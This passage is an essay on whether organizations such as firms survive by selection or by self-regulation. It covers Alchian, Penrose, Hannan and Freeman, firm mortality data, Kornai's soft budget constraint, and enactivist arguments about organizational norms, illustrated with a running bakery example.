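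This account explains how a population of firms can come to look sensible. Suppose wages rise and every businessman in a survey says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm becomes more mechanized, as the textbook predicts, even though no firm replaced workers with machinery in response to the higher wages.

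Alchian's criterion needs a qualification, as the bakery with twelve months of cash shows. A firm can survive losses until its reserves and credit run out, so profit determines which firms survive only over periods longer than those can cover. Survival data are needed to tell how strictly it does so in practice.

### Penrose's objection

Edith Penrose, an economist who later wrote an influential book on how firms grow, attacked this way of thinking in "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm" (1952). Her main complaint, in a passage that Liberty Fund (2017) quotes, was that such analogies suggest explanations that do not depend on the "conscious willed decisions of human beings". Firms consist of people who want things and make plans, so a theory that ignores their motives leaves out the most important cause of what firms do. She thought that calling an innovation a chance mutation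 left it unexplained, when the obvious explanation was that it came from someone's deliberate effort.

She also worried about the analogy's political effects. In *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, Levallois points to her remark that the analogy gives the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and distracts from questions of ethics and public policy. She cited the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who compared the growth of a large business to growing a prize rose by sacrificing the early buds around it.

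Alchian answered in 1953 that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He said he had added the analogy because readers of an earlier draft thought it would help. In *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, Levallois (2008) partly supports him, arguing that the theory's logic comes from statistics, particularly the physics of large numbers of molecules. Alchian remarks in his own footnotes that atoms don't know the laws of nature, which is consistent with Levallois's argument.

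The reply answers the complaint about biology but not the one about decisions. A theory that treats bakers as plants leaves out their motives, and so does one that treats them as molecules. Alchian had already given a better defense in the 1950 paper, where he wrote that he did not deny purposive behavior and that a theorist could add it to the model. He and Penrose were largely answering different questions. Alchian's filter explains well why so few bakeries sell bread below cost for years, whatever their owners intended, but it doesn't explain why a particular bakery raised its price in March. To explain that, we have to refer to the owner's decision.

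Penrose also objected that knowing which firms will survive amounts to knowing how to make a profit, a point Garcia Gojon (2023) takes up in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*. If the economist can find out which road has the gasoline, the travelers presumably can too, and they would no longer choose at random. Garcia Gojon likewise concludes that a realistic theory needs entrepreneurs who seek profit by judgment and calculation.

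The objection works against the Chicago example, where the economist has a better map. It works less well against the example of rising wages, where the economist knows only that machinery has become relatively more advantageous. A particular baker couldn't work out from that alone whether a new dough mixer would pay for itself.

In 1955 Penrose proposed an alternative that kept part of the biological picture. She agreed that firms tend by nature to grow, but argued that their growth depends on human motives, usually the businessman's search for profit. Levallois reports that she became friendlier toward evolutionary economics late in life.

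### Slow firms and changing populations

Sociologists reached a conclusion close to Alchian's through a different argument. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, first published in 1977, Hannan and Freeman (2013) argued that strong pressures keep an organization's structure from changing. They therefore proposed that theorists study competition and selection among many organizations, as an alternative to the prevailing view that organizations adapt to their surroundings.

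The bakery is hard to change because the owner has paid for ovens that suit bread and not cakes, the bakers have arranged their lives around starting at three in the morning, and regular customers expect rye on Tuesdays. Now suppose a town has twenty bakeries, of which fifteen close at noon and five stay open until evening. People start buying bread on the way home from work. Over several years, nine of the early-closing bakeries fail and four new evening ones open. The proportion of evening bakeries rises from 25 to 60 percent without any bakery changing its hours. The town's bakeries have adapted to commuters only as a group, through closures and openings.

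In a second paper in 1984, Hannan and Freeman derived the resistance to change that they had previously assumed. Hannan describes it as a theorem derived from an evolutionary argument, which runs roughly as follows. Customers, lenders and courts favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they have done. Reliability requires routines that stay the same from day to day, and such routines are hard to change. Selection for reliability therefore leaves a population of organizations that change slowly. In later work with other colleagues, Hannan argued that the effect is stronger when people are worse at predicting the effects of a change.

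Managers do try to change their organizations, but Hannan and Freeman claim that core features change slowly relative to the surroundings. A bakery's owner can raise the price of a loaf overnight. Switching to evening hours is harder, because the night bakers may leave and the morning customers may find another shop before commuters notice the new sign. A change that would help the bakery in the long run can put it out of business first. Other researchers later gave more weight to changes within existing organizations, so the balance between change and replacement probably varies from trade to trade.

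### Regulation and selection

Biologists also have to distinguish these two processes. If a technician puts an antibiotic into a dish of bacteria, most of the cells may die while a few resistant ones multiply. The population becomes resistant, although the survivors were resistant all along. Unlike these survivors, a cell that swims away from a poison shows adaptivity, because it detects the danger and acts on it.

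Hannan and Freeman's account and Alchian's model of random choice both describe a filter like the antibiotic. Both can be correct about which firms last without giving us any reason to think that a firm regulates itself. Alchian's imitators come closer, but they do not fully regulate themselves. A baker who copies a successful rival's markup without checking her own cash balance is like a bacterium that swims toward a nutrient whether or not it can use it.

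Barnard describes regulation when he writes about executives who find out how people are responding and correct their mistakes. Pfeffer and Salancik also describe it, in managers who look for a second mill before the first one fails them. Simon's balance of contributions and inducements is by itself only a condition that has to hold, as a sufficient supply of sugar is for the bacterium. But Simon added that the people in control will attend to this balance whatever their personal aims. An owner who mainly wants to be admired for her bread, for example, still has to pay the mill. Simon said that people in control attend to the balance either by changing the product to suit customers or by using their resources better.

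The difference doesn't always show in the accounts. Suppose two bakeries in different towns both start with the figures above. One owner works out that she has twelve months, raises the price to 4.60 euros, loses 3 percent of her sales and ends up with a small profit. The other never looks at her bank statements, but a rival closes, her sales rise by 15 percent, and she just breaks even. Both bakeries are still open two years later, so counting survivors wouldn't distinguish them. Telling them apart would require knowing what each owner noticed and did, which is the kind of evidence Penrose wanted economists to consider.

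Even in the first bakery, it was the owner who noticed the danger. Barnard could count her decision as one of the bakery's coordinated activities. He goes further in a passage that appears in *An Approach to the Organization Economy*, writing that an organization's ends develop on the basis of its "good", by which he means its internal or external equilibrium. The claim that an equilibrium can be good *for* a bakery needs a separate argument.

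Firms differ in how much their regulation depends on one person. If nobody watches the bakery's cash while the owner is on vacation, the regulation is hers. In a larger firm, a bookkeeper may report the cash balance every month, and the managers may be required to meet and decide what to cut when it is low. People still do all the work, but the practice can continue after they have all been replaced.

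## How strictly revenue decides which firms survive

If firms depend on revenue to survive, a firm that keeps losing money should close once its savings and credit run out, and a firm that makes money should usually stay open. This is hard to test because most statistics record when a firm disappears but not why, and many firms that disappear had plenty of money.

### Half of listed companies disappear in about a decade

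*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) covers 26,561 companies whose shares traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, using data from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. It counts a company as born in the year it first reported sales in the database and as dead in the year it stopped. A firm founded in 1920 that first sold shares to the public in 1980 would count as born around 1980.

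The simplest model of company deaths gives every company the same yearly risk $\lambda$ of disappearing, whatever its age. The share of companies still alive after $t$ years, and the time it takes for half of them to disappear, are then

$$S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}.$$

This model fitted the data well in every business sector, so a company listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for five. Leaving out companies that were still listed when the study ended gives an estimated half-life of seven years, which is too low because those companies lasted longest. Three methods that include them gave 10.5, 10.8 and 11.9 years.

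A British count fits these estimates surprisingly well. *Corporate Darwinism* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived the 70 years from 1948. A half-life of 10.5 years would leave about 15.

The model is less accurate for very young and very old companies. Fewer companies disappear in their first few years on the market than it predicts, and more seem to last a very long time. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if a hundred million companies each had a 10 percent risk of disappearing each year, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are centuries old. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder supposedly founded in 578, lasted until 2006.

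The causes of death matter more for the question of revenue.

| How the company left the data | Share of exits |
|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% |
| Other | 28.0% |
| No longer listed | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Privatization | 2.8% |

Bankruptcies and liquidations together make up only 8 percent of exits. The true share of failures is probably higher, since the categories "other" and "no longer listed" may include some, and a struggling company may sell itself to a rival before its money runs out. But even if every company in those two categories had failed, failures would account for only about half of all exits.

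A merger can also leave most of a firm intact. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a study of 53 companies that had dropped out of Britain's FTSE 100 share index by 2021, compares some takeovers to a caterpillar becoming a butterfly. If a chain buys the bakery and keeps its staff, recipes and customers, the bakery's sales still pay for more baking, so the loop continues even though the company no longer exists. If the chain buys the bakery only to get rid of a competitor, the loop ends, however profitable the bakery was. Both cases would count as mergers in a table like this one. The half-life therefore measures how long a company stays separate and listed, which may be much shorter than the time it could have covered its costs.

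### Whether new firms are more fragile

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organizations die more often than old ones, a pattern known as the liability of newness. According to Daepp and colleagues, the usual explanation is that new firms tend to be small and need time to acquire skills and build relationships. A new bakery, for example, has no regular customers, and the mill may refuse to deliver flour on credit. Researchers have found the pattern among American manufacturing plants and among Argentinian and Irish newspapers.

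Official figures for new businesses support Stinchcombe. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013, counting each place of business separately. About 20 percent closed within a year, and 34.7 percent were still operating in 2023. After the first year, an average of roughly 9 percent of the remaining establishments closed each year.

Newer and longer series show the same pattern. Sherwood News (2025) reports that 51.6 percent of American firms founded in March 2019 were still operating five years later. Of the firms founded since 1994, about a third lasted ten years, a fifth lasted twenty and 13 percent lasted thirty. These rounded figures imply a yearly risk of closing of about 5 percent in the second decade and 4 percent in the third. Statistics Poland's *Non-financial enterprises established in 2024* (2025) reports that 68.4 percent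 of the enterprises that started in 2024 were still active in 2025.

These results are compatible with a constant risk for listed companies because Daepp and colleagues start measuring only when a company sells shares to the public. By then, it has usually survived its most dangerous years and has just raised money from investors. Money can protect a new firm too. Daepp and colleagues describe a study of West German businesses in which Brüderl and Schüssler found that firms were fairly safe immediately after their founding and became more vulnerable as they spent their starting capital.

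The risk of closing can fall as firms age even if no firm gets better at surviving, because the fragile ones tend to close first. Suppose 200 bakeries open. Half are fragile, with a 30 percent risk of closing each year, and half are sturdy, with a 5 percent risk. In the first year, 17.5 percent of them close. After ten years nearly all the fragile ones have gone, and only about 6 percent of the remaining bakeries close each year, although no bakery has become safer. Brüderl and Schüssler thought selection was a more likely explanation than adaptation for the liability of newness.

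### Losses that somebody else covers

Many firms close, but survival rates don't show whether losses are the cause. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied an economy in which losses usually didn't close firms. He said that a firm has a hard budget constraint if it ultimately has to cover its costs from its sales, even if it can borrow for a while, and a soft budget constraint if it expects someone else to cover its losses.

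The help can come as a subsidy, a tax exemption or a loan the bank doesn't insist on getting back. Where the state controls prices, officials can also let a firm charge more whenever its costs rise, so that its customers pay for the loss. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) says that a firm's budget constraint is softer the more likely the firm thinks such help is. A firm that has never needed a rescue can therefore have a soft budget constraint if its managers have seen the state rescue other firms.

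Kornai and Matits (1984), in *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, tested the idea on the balance sheets of all Hungarian state-owned firms from 1975 to 1980 (1,636 firms in 1980). They compared each firm's profit after all transfers with the profit it would have made if the state had neither taxed nor subsidized it that year.

In 1980, 24 percent of the firms made a loss before transfers. In the official accounts, which already included many taxes and subsidies, the figure was 2.3 percent. After all transfers it was 0.18 percent, or about three firms in the country. The state also took a lot of profit from the most successful firms. In industry, the correlation between profitability before and after transfers was 0.01, so the first was almost useless for predicting the second. In agriculture the correlation was 0.73, which shows that the two can stay closely related under state ownership.

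Losses rarely led to closure. More than 20 percent of the firms made losses before transfers throughout the period, but the authorities closed or merged only 6.5 percent in five years, and those were mostly not the unprofitable ones. In light industry in 1978, firms about to disappear had earned 21.5 percent on their assets, while the survivors had earned 8.8 percent. Kornai and Matits compared the two groups by industry and year, and the firms that disappeared had been more profitable in seven of the nine comparisons. They concluded that a firm's life depended "on the authority and not on the market".

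These profit figures depend on prices that the state often set far from costs. A well-run bakery would lose money if officials held the price of bread below the price of flour. Kornai and Matits therefore don't treat profit before transfers as a measure of efficiency. Their main finding, that revenue clearly didn't decide which firms survived, still holds because it doesn't depend on how efficient the firms were.

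Budget constraints can also harden. Kornai later described Hungary as having cut subsidies substantially, so that a firm that kept losing money would eventually have to close, except in privileged sectors such as banking. In *The soft budget constraint*, Kornai (2014) objects to confining the concept to bailouts of loss-making socialist firms and argues that the problem can appear in many kinds of organization.

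Guriev explains in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* why officials might keep a failing state-owned firm open even in a market economy. Selling the firm would mean recognizing the loss and admitting that the official who supervised it had failed, while keeping it open leaves some chance that it will recover. The firm's survival then depends partly on how selling it would affect that official's career.

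### People who need a failing organization

Governments keep some unsuccessful organizations open, and Meyer and Zucker argue in *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989) that people who depend on such organizations do too. They distinguish how well an organization performs from how long it lasts. They hold that many organizations fail for years without disappearing, contrary to the view that efficient organizations constantly replace inefficient ones.

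An owner who is unhappy with her profits can invest in something else, but an employee with a mortgage in a town with few other jobs has less choice and may be willing to give up a lot to keep the firm running. When the employee-owned American meatpacker Rath was bankrupt in 1985, more than 100 of its workers filled the courtroom (*Ailing Rath Seeks Way to Salvage What's Left*, Los Angeles Times, 1985). One proposal was for workers to invest millions of dollars to reopen the plant.

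The bakery that loses 5,000 euros a month could survive in a similar way. Its staff might accept a 10 percent pay cut, which saves 2,000, and the town council might contribute 3,000 because the nearest other bread shop is far away. The bakery would then break even. It may go on for decades without earning its owner a profit, and an investor would call it "permanently failing" by that standard. But it still attracts the resources it needs and meets Simon's condition for survival, since the staff, the council, the customers and the owner all still prefer to take part.

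Lenders can also keep a firm going. Economists call a firm a zombie if its business doesn't earn enough to pay the interest on its debts, usually for several years in a row. Suppose a bakery earns 100 euros a month before interest but owes 30,000 euros at 6 percent a year, which comes to 150 euros a month in interest. The bakery is a zombie, but if the lender keeps renewing the loan, 60,000 euros in savings would cover the monthly shortfall of 50 euros for a hundred years.

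If the interest rate fell to 3 percent, the same bakery would owe 75 euros a month and would no longer be a zombie, even if its sales stayed the same. Estimates of how many zombies an economy contains therefore depend partly on interest rates, as well as on how many bad years the definition requires and whether it excludes young firms, which often borrow before they have many customers. The label identifies firms whose ordinary business can't support their debts, but it doesn't measure how close they are to closing, which depends on their savings and their lenders' patience.

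### Solvent firms that close

The opposite exception is a firm that closes even though it can pay its bills. The owner of a healthy bakery may retire with no successor, pay her debts, sell the ovens and keep the money left over. In survival statistics that record only whether a business is still operating, her bakery looks the same as one that went bankrupt. According to Eurostat figures reported by Yanatma (2025), 2.8 million businesses closed in the European Union in 2023, or 8.5 percent of the total, but that count alone doesn't show how many had run out of money.

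The available breakdowns show only roughly how strictly revenue decides which firms survive. Liquidations made up 3.5 percent of exits among the North American companies, but a liquidation can happen either because a company is insolvent or because its solvent owners decide to stop. The Hungarian state closed or merged firms that were mostly profitable, which is the clearest case of an owner ending healthy firms, but the 6.5 percent figure includes mergers as well as closures. Small family businesses probably close because of a retirement more often than large companies do, since a large company can replace its manager.

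Revenue still plays a part in some solvent closures. Suppose the bakery brings its owner 1,500 euros a month and a supermarket offers her a job at 3,000. If she closes the bakery to take the job, a solvent firm has closed because it didn't earn enough to keep her. Had it brought in 4,000, she might have stayed, or somebody might have bought it when she retired. A firm therefore often needs more income to last than to pay its debts, and how much more depends on what else the people involved could do.

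### What a rescue does to the loop

Whether a bakery is precarious depends on what happens to its baking if it stops selling. If it closes because its owner retires, that doesn't show it was precarious, just as a cell's death in boiling water doesn't show that the cell was, because the closure and the death both have outside causes.

An ordinary private bakery would also stop baking if it lost its revenue, but savings can delay this for a very long time. Of two bakeries that are equally precarious in this sense, one may be a month from closing and the other a century. A cell falls apart soon after it loses its membrane, whereas a firm with a large bank balance can keep paying people to bake bread that nobody buys.

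A partly subsidized firm still depends on revenue from its customers. The town council's 3,000 euros keep the bakery open only because customers supply most of the rest of the money it needs. If they all left, the bakery would lose 45,000 euros a month and soon close despite the subsidy.

A full guarantee, by contrast, would break the loop that made the bakery precarious. If the council promised to pay for all wages and flour whether or not anyone bought bread, baking would no longer depend on selling. The Hungarian firms came closer to this than private firms usually do, since transfers removed nearly all losses, including large ones. But the figures don't show that the state would have kept paying a factory with no customers, and the authorities could close a firm whenever they chose.

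Even a firm with a guarantee may have to do something to keep it. If the council pays only as long as the bakery employs eight people and its owner argues for the subsidy every spring, those activities now bring in the money that sales used to. They are part of a new loop, in which the subsidy pays for the staff whose jobs justify it. The council, like the customers, is outside this loop. A rescued firm stops being precarious only if the money would keep coming whatever the firm did. Otherwise, it has found another way to secure resources, much as Pfeffer and Salancik would expect.

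Kornai and Matits give some reason to think that many Hungarian firms had found such a way. They judged that good connections with the authorities mattered much more to a firm than how buyers received its products, and they mention continual lobbying over taxes and subsidies. A director who spent his time at the ministry instead of with customers was looking after the supply the factory depended on.

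## Whether the need to survive gives an organization norms

A factory director who lobbies for subsidies and a baker who watches her cash balance are both keeping an organization going. Some philosophers conclude that the factory and the bakery have norms of their own, and they argue from survival, as others do for the bacterium. The argument has three premises:

1. A closed and precarious system can last only under certain conditions, and its own organizational pattern determines which ones.
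2. Whatever moves such a system away from failure is good for it, and whatever moves it toward failure is bad for it.
3. Some organizations are closed and precarious systems, and they regulate themselves to stay clear of failure.

Those organizations therefore have intrinsic norms. If this is right, solvency is good for the bakery itself, regardless of what the owner, Ana and the assistant want.

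The argument comes from the enactive approach, a school of thought whose members include Di Paolo, Thompson and Barandiaran. *The enactive naturalization of normativity* (Mojica, 2021) explains that enactivists take self-maintenance as the basic norm and hold that biological, cognitive and social norms are continuous.

The first premise is the least controversial. A bakery needs flour and a law firm doesn't, because of what each of them does, and nobody had to assign these needs. The surroundings matter too. In *The Normativity of Group Agents*, Lewis-Martin borrows an example from the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem in which the better color for a butterfly depends on where it lives. Black butterflies were more vigorous than grey ones of the same species, but birds could spot them more easily against tree bark. The black ones replaced the grey in the industrial areas of England and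 Germany, where there were fewer birds.

Lewis-Martin also draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who noticed that new abilities bring new needs. An animal can move, unlike a plant, but it also has to move because it has no roots to feed it. Similarly, a bakery that starts delivering to hotels can sell more bread, but it then has to keep a van running.

### Minimal norms and the norms that members add

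Lewis-Martin develops the argument for organizations in most detail. He wants to explain why groups so often act against the interests of their own members, as when a firm sets sales targets that wear out the staff who must meet them. He thinks the cause is often the group's structure rather than the person giving the orders, in which case anyone who replaces that person will probably give the same orders. He also thinks a group's most basic norms come from what its structure requires in order to persist.

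These are its "minimal" norms. A business follows market trends, looks for cheaper materials and labor, and lobbies against laws that would stop it from outsourcing. Lewis-Martin compares the lobbying to an organism altering its surroundings to suit its needs.

People bring other norms into the groups they join, and he calls these "extra-minimal". A fast-food chain might close on Sundays because its founders are religious. A clothing company might pay more for ethically sourced materials and accept a smaller profit. These norms can last as long as the group can afford them.

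The minimal norms limit what members can add, since a clothing company that pays too much for its cotton will go out of business. They also influence what members do within that limit. Managers are employed to advance the company's ends, so they are well placed to notice that cheaper cotton would make the company safer. The ethical norm is therefore always under pressure, even in a company that can easily afford it. Lewis-Martin concludes that we should always expect moral conditions inside a group agent to get worse unless something in its surroundings prevents this.

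He also explains why people follow group norms they dislike. They need the wages, they have accepted a role, and the division of labor may hide what their work is for. Many also believe that everyone has a duty to contribute to society by working. He recommends new laws and strikes rather than blaming greedy individuals, although he adds that individuals can still be culpable.

All this seems true of many workplaces, but it is weak evidence that the firm itself has a norm, since these motives all belong to its members. A clerk who processes unfair fines because she needs her salary would do so whether or not the company had any norms beyond those of its managers and owners.

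### Which groups qualify

Lewis-Martin has businesses, political parties, universities and charities in mind. Elsewhere he uses Di Paolo and Thompson's test for closure to separate group agents from looser gatherings. Two friends who agree to paint a house don't pass, because if one is injured the other can carry on painting. If the same two start a house-painting company in which one finds the jobs and the other paints, neither activity can continue for long without the other, so they may be a group agent. Lewis-Martin holds that if one partner leaves and the other takes over both roles, the group has ended and only a person with a business remains.

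A university passes the test more easily because teachers need students, students need someone to enroll them, and everyone on the staff needs the payroll office. He also includes a case that most people would leave out, in which strangers on a beach form a chain to get a lifebelt to a struggling swimmer. If someone in the middle loses their grip, the chain breaks and endangers the people farther out. He counts the chain even though it lasts only a few minutes.

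He places customers outside a business, as food and water are outside an animal. The business can't last without them, but they aren't part of it. The closure test doesn't quite draw this boundary, though it is the natural one. Ana can go elsewhere just as a customer can, yet the loop includes her shifts. By the same reasoning, it should include customers' purchases, because buying a loaf and selling it are a single event, which stops if the bakery closes. The test separates activities from people, and separating staff from customers requires something else, such as employment contracts. The distinction can also blur in practice, as with the self-service checkouts he mentions, where customers do the cashier's work.

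### Flocks, ant colonies and countries

Stapleton and Froese applied Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency to groups of animals, starting with flocks. In a well-known computer simulation, moving agents flock together by following three rules: avoid collisions, match the velocity of neighbors, and stay near the center of the group. Stapleton and Froese allow that a flock may be an individual, because the birds' own interactions, rather than an observer, form it. It also moves under its own power, but it fails on normativity. A flock exists only as long as the birds follow the rules. Changing the rules would end it, so a flock can't be in trouble and do something about it.

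This conclusion depends on how well three rules describe real birds. If starlings bunch together when a falcon attacks, each might just be trying to get away from the edge. The flock's apparent defense would then need no norms beyond the birds' own, although someone could argue that the flock is protecting itself.

Stapleton and Froese regard colonies of ants, bees and termites as perhaps the clearest case of an agent composed of agents. The insects are so specialized that they can't survive alone. Chemical markers distinguish members of one colony from those of another, so an ant can't join any colony it likes, and the colony produces its own new members. The insects respond to food stores, outside threats and the temperature of the nest, and their responses keep these within the range the colony can tolerate. A bee will even sting an intruder when doing so kills the bee. Stapleton and Froese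 still hesitate because a colony has no body of its own, so when ants move to a new nest, each one has to walk there.

In their view, an animal's cells may have the opposite problem. The body controls its cells so tightly that it can make some of them destroy themselves, and it is unclear whether cells under that much control still act by their own norms.

Stapleton and Froese (2015) are cautious about human groups. They write that founding a country creates a new individual with its own norms and dealings with other countries, and that cultural institutions "may potentially fit the criteria". They also treat agency as a matter of degree that can vary over time, so a lizard that plays dead until a cat loses interest is still an agent.

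The evidence cited about human institutions mostly concerns individuality and action. An institution may outlast its members and count as a legal person without having needs and responding to them. A colony has needs and responds to them, as when its nest gets too hot. A firm is a better example than a country of an institution that responds to its needs, because its managers can see its cash running low and act in time.

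Stapleton and Froese add that we should be glad human societies fall short of the ant colony, since people would lose much of their liberty if their societies became more like one. This is a problem for the argument from survival. An ant colony is a convincing agent partly because its members have nowhere else to go, but the staff of most firms can, fortunately, leave.

### When the staff can work elsewhere

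The third premise requires that an organization's activities decline without the organization. The obvious reply to the worry about Ana, that she will survive the bakery's closing but her work there won't, is true only by definition, because nobody can work at a bakery that no longer exists. Two friends likewise can't go on painting a house together after one of them leaves, and Lewis-Martin doesn't want to count them.

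A firm is precarious if its activities depend on it to continue. For this to be a substantive claim, we have to describe those activities without mentioning the firm. If a baker can be making the same rye bread in another shop within a month, her baking hardly depended on the first bakery. A taxi company barely meets the condition if its drivers can switch to a rival dispatcher the same evening.

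Other organizations meet this condition more fully. The members of a surgical team could all find jobs in other hospitals, but they have learned to work together. The nurse knows which instrument this surgeon will want next, and the anesthetist knows how long she usually takes. If the hospital closes and the team scatters, its members will go on working, but nobody will be able to do what the team did until a new team has learned it. The coordination between them runs down, and Barnard defined an organization as coordinated activities.

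The premise therefore seems true of some organizations and only slightly true of others. This is consistent with Stapleton and Froese's view that agency comes in degrees.

A more radical criticism, which would stop the argument earlier, comes from Cowley and Gahrn-Andersen (2015). In *Deflating Autonomy*, they argue that not even individual human subjects are organizationally closed, since people depend on artifacts, institutions and languages to live as they do. But closure in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense is compatible with such dependence, so this argument doesn't show that no group is closed. Cowley and Gahrn-Andersen do have good reason to be careful with the word "autonomy", which suggests far more independence than closure requires.

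### Who notices the danger

Suppose a clothing company tests a new jacket and customers hate it. An analyst reads their comments, sees that the jacket will lose money and warns the managers, who cancel it. The third premise requires that the company regulate itself, but in this example an analyst and some managers did the regulating.

"Sense-making" is the process by which things come to matter to an organism. A bear in the wild, for example, strikes us as a threat before we have reasoned about it. Lewis-Martin thinks it would be contentious to say that groups do this themselves. Their members do it for them, and some, such as analysts, do it full-time. He considers the result "functionally analogous" to sense-making in an organism.

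We say that a bacterium detects sugar even though only a part of it does, so the fact that only a part of the company noticed the danger doesn't show that the company failed to notice it. An objector would have to argue that an analyst is a different sort of part from a sensor molecule. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk 2024) describes one important difference. Members of a group, unlike the cells of a body, can know how the whole is doing and change their behavior because of that knowledge.

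Knowledge of this kind makes groups better at regulating themselves, but it also gives their members a choice. A bookkeeper who discovers the company is nearly bankrupt can warn the managers, or she can say nothing and look for another job. Unlike a sensor molecule's response, her warning can't be explained without knowing what she wanted, perhaps to keep her job or to do it well.

The analyst's standard also matters. If the board has told her to flag any product with a margin below 20 percent, she works like a thermostat that someone else has set. Barandiaran and colleagues excluded fixed controllers of this kind from an agent's own regulation. If the company instead raises the required margin when cash is short and lowers it when cash is plentiful, the standard depends on the company's condition, much as some bacteria respond only to nutrients they can use. A company with such a rule has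 a better claim to regulate itself, but people still had to invent the rule, and they did so for a purpose.

Tomczyk concludes that groups can be autonomous agents even though they aren't alive. In her view, a group's norms form as its members interact, mostly through language, and don't come from outside the group. But she also holds that the living members are directly responsible for meeting the conditions of asymmetry and normativity, so she comes close to conceding that the norms belong to the members, not the group.

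She could reply that it depends on where we draw the boundary. She cites the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins, who returned to the kitten warmed by its mother. Barandiaran and colleagues had said that the kitten isn't acting. Cummins pointed out that if we treat the mother and kitten as one system, the source of the movement lies inside it, and the family of cats is acting. Likewise, whether the analyst or the company notices the danger depends on which one we draw the line around. This way of talking is harmless, but it doesn't help the argument from survival, because an intrinsic norm was supposed to exist regardless of where an observer drew the line.

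### From "must" to "ought"

Even if a firm is precarious and regulates itself, the second premise still depends on a step from what the firm needs in order to last to what is good for it. "The bakery must raise its prices" may mean only that the bakery will close otherwise. In the same sense, a car must have oil to keep running, and nobody infers that oil is good for the car in any sense that should matter to the car.

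A defender will answer that cars don't maintain themselves. Stapleton and Froese (2016) write in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment* that an agent's goal must arise from its own self-producing and self-maintaining activity. The car needs oil only because people want it to run, whereas the bakery's need for revenue comes from its own cycle of baking, selling and paying.

This shows that the two needs have different sources, but it doesn't explain why meeting the bakery's need is good. Villalobos and Ward raised the same doubt about the bacterium, but it is harder to set aside for firms. With the bacterium, we can at least say that a living thing will be gone. Suppose everyone at the bakery would rather do something else. Ana is going to run her own shop, the assistant is going back to college and the owner wants to retire. The customers like the new bakery across the street just as much,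 and the mill has other buyers. They all agree to close, and the loop of baking, selling and paying ends. If the second premise is true, something bad has happened to the bakery, but it is hard to believe that this gives anyone even a slight reason for regret.

The premise is about what is bad for the bakery itself. Some people will defend it by saying that it might be a pity if a language or an old craft disappeared, but that would be a loss to the world, or to people who value such things.

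Stapleton and Froese would probably agree in this case, because in 2016 they required more of an agent than self-maintenance. They argue that any genuine agent has a biological body, even if a distributed one, and that it must live through that body in a way that involves feeling. Lewis-Martin says that groups "cannot be scared, or hurt, or worried", so the organizations he describes don't qualify as agents under this stricter condition. He can reject the condition, because his account relies only on structure and viability, but he then has to explain what makes survival good for something that can't mind whether it survives.

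He also argues that a group has to maintain itself to have any norms at all. A company that has closed can't buy ethical cotton, for example. This is correct, and it gives anyone with plans for the company a reason to keep it solvent, but that reason comes from their plans. Similarly, a chess player has to stay awake to win, and she values staying awake during the game because she wants to win. Survival could therefore be necessary for all of a group's other norms without being a norm itself.

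### How much profit survival requires

Lewis-Martin says that businesses spend money on research to increase their profits, not just to break even, and that this makes them more viable. But the philosopher Nathaniel Barrett argues in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that norms, as enactive theorists usually define them, are purely negative. They count against states that threaten the system's survival but don't rank the many states in which it survives. If he is right, a bakery that comfortably covers its costs already meets its own norm, and further profit is neither better nor worse for it.

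Barrett's point needs an adjustment, because firms face luck. A clothing company may average a profit and still hit a run of bad months that uses up its savings. Suppose it has reserves of $c$ euros and keeps an average profit of $m$ euros a month, with a standard deviation of $s$. If the months are independent of one another, the chance that it will ever run out of money is roughly

$$P=e^{-2mc/s^2}.$$

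With 600,000 euros in reserve and a standard deviation of 100,000, this gives the following results.

| Average monthly profit that stays in the company (euros) | Chance of ever running out |
|---|---|
| 0 | Certain, sooner or later |
| 10,000 | 30% |
| 20,000 | 9% |
| 30,000 | 2.7% |
| 40,000 | 0.8% |
| 80,000 | Less than 0.01% |

Breaking even is therefore not safe, and Lewis-Martin is right that a company that wants to last has good reason to aim higher. But nearly all of the benefit comes from the first 40,000 euros of profit. Doubling that profit removes a risk of less than 1 percent, so the need to survive gives the company very little reason to pursue it.

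Now suppose that the company could keep 40,000 euros a month, and that ethical cotton would cost it an extra 10,000. Buying the cotton would raise its chance of failure from 0.8 to 2.7 percent. This is the loss of robustness that Lewis-Martin describes, but it is small. If the owners instead paid themselves 20,000 a month in dividends, the chance would rise to 9 percent. If a firm's own norm is to survive, we should therefore expect at least as much pressure against dividends as against fair prices for farmers, but most companies don't behave that way.

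Owners who never receive a dividend will often sell the company or close it, so a company may need to pay dividends to survive, just as it needs to pay wages. But the amount of profit it needs then depends on how much its owners insist on. Pursuing more profit also doesn't always make a firm safer. A bakery that borrows heavily to open three new shops may raise both its expected profit and its risk of bankruptcy.

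Competition gives Lewis-Martin a better argument. If rival clothing companies buy cheap cotton and cut their prices, the company's 40,000 a month may shrink to 10,000, all of which would go toward the ethical cotton. His expectation that moral conditions will get worse is plausible in a market like that, but less plausible where the company has few rivals or its customers will pay more for ethical clothes.

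In their 2016 chapter, Stapleton and Froese distinguish needs from wants. A need is a definite lack that an agent can fill. A want can be an open-ended search for something that isn't there yet, and they think it probably requires a more explicit awareness of oneself. Pursuing profit without limit looks much more like a want, and the people who own or run a company are the obvious ones to have that want.

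Barrett thinks that enactive theory needs positive values, because he doubts that mere persistence can account for growth, creativity or enjoyment. But he finds it hard to see where these values would come from, since a standard beyond survival seems incompatible with the system's autonomy. Lewis-Martin's answer for groups is that members supply the further values. This is sensible, but it means that all of an organization's aims beyond survival come from its members.

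### A committee that ought to dissolve

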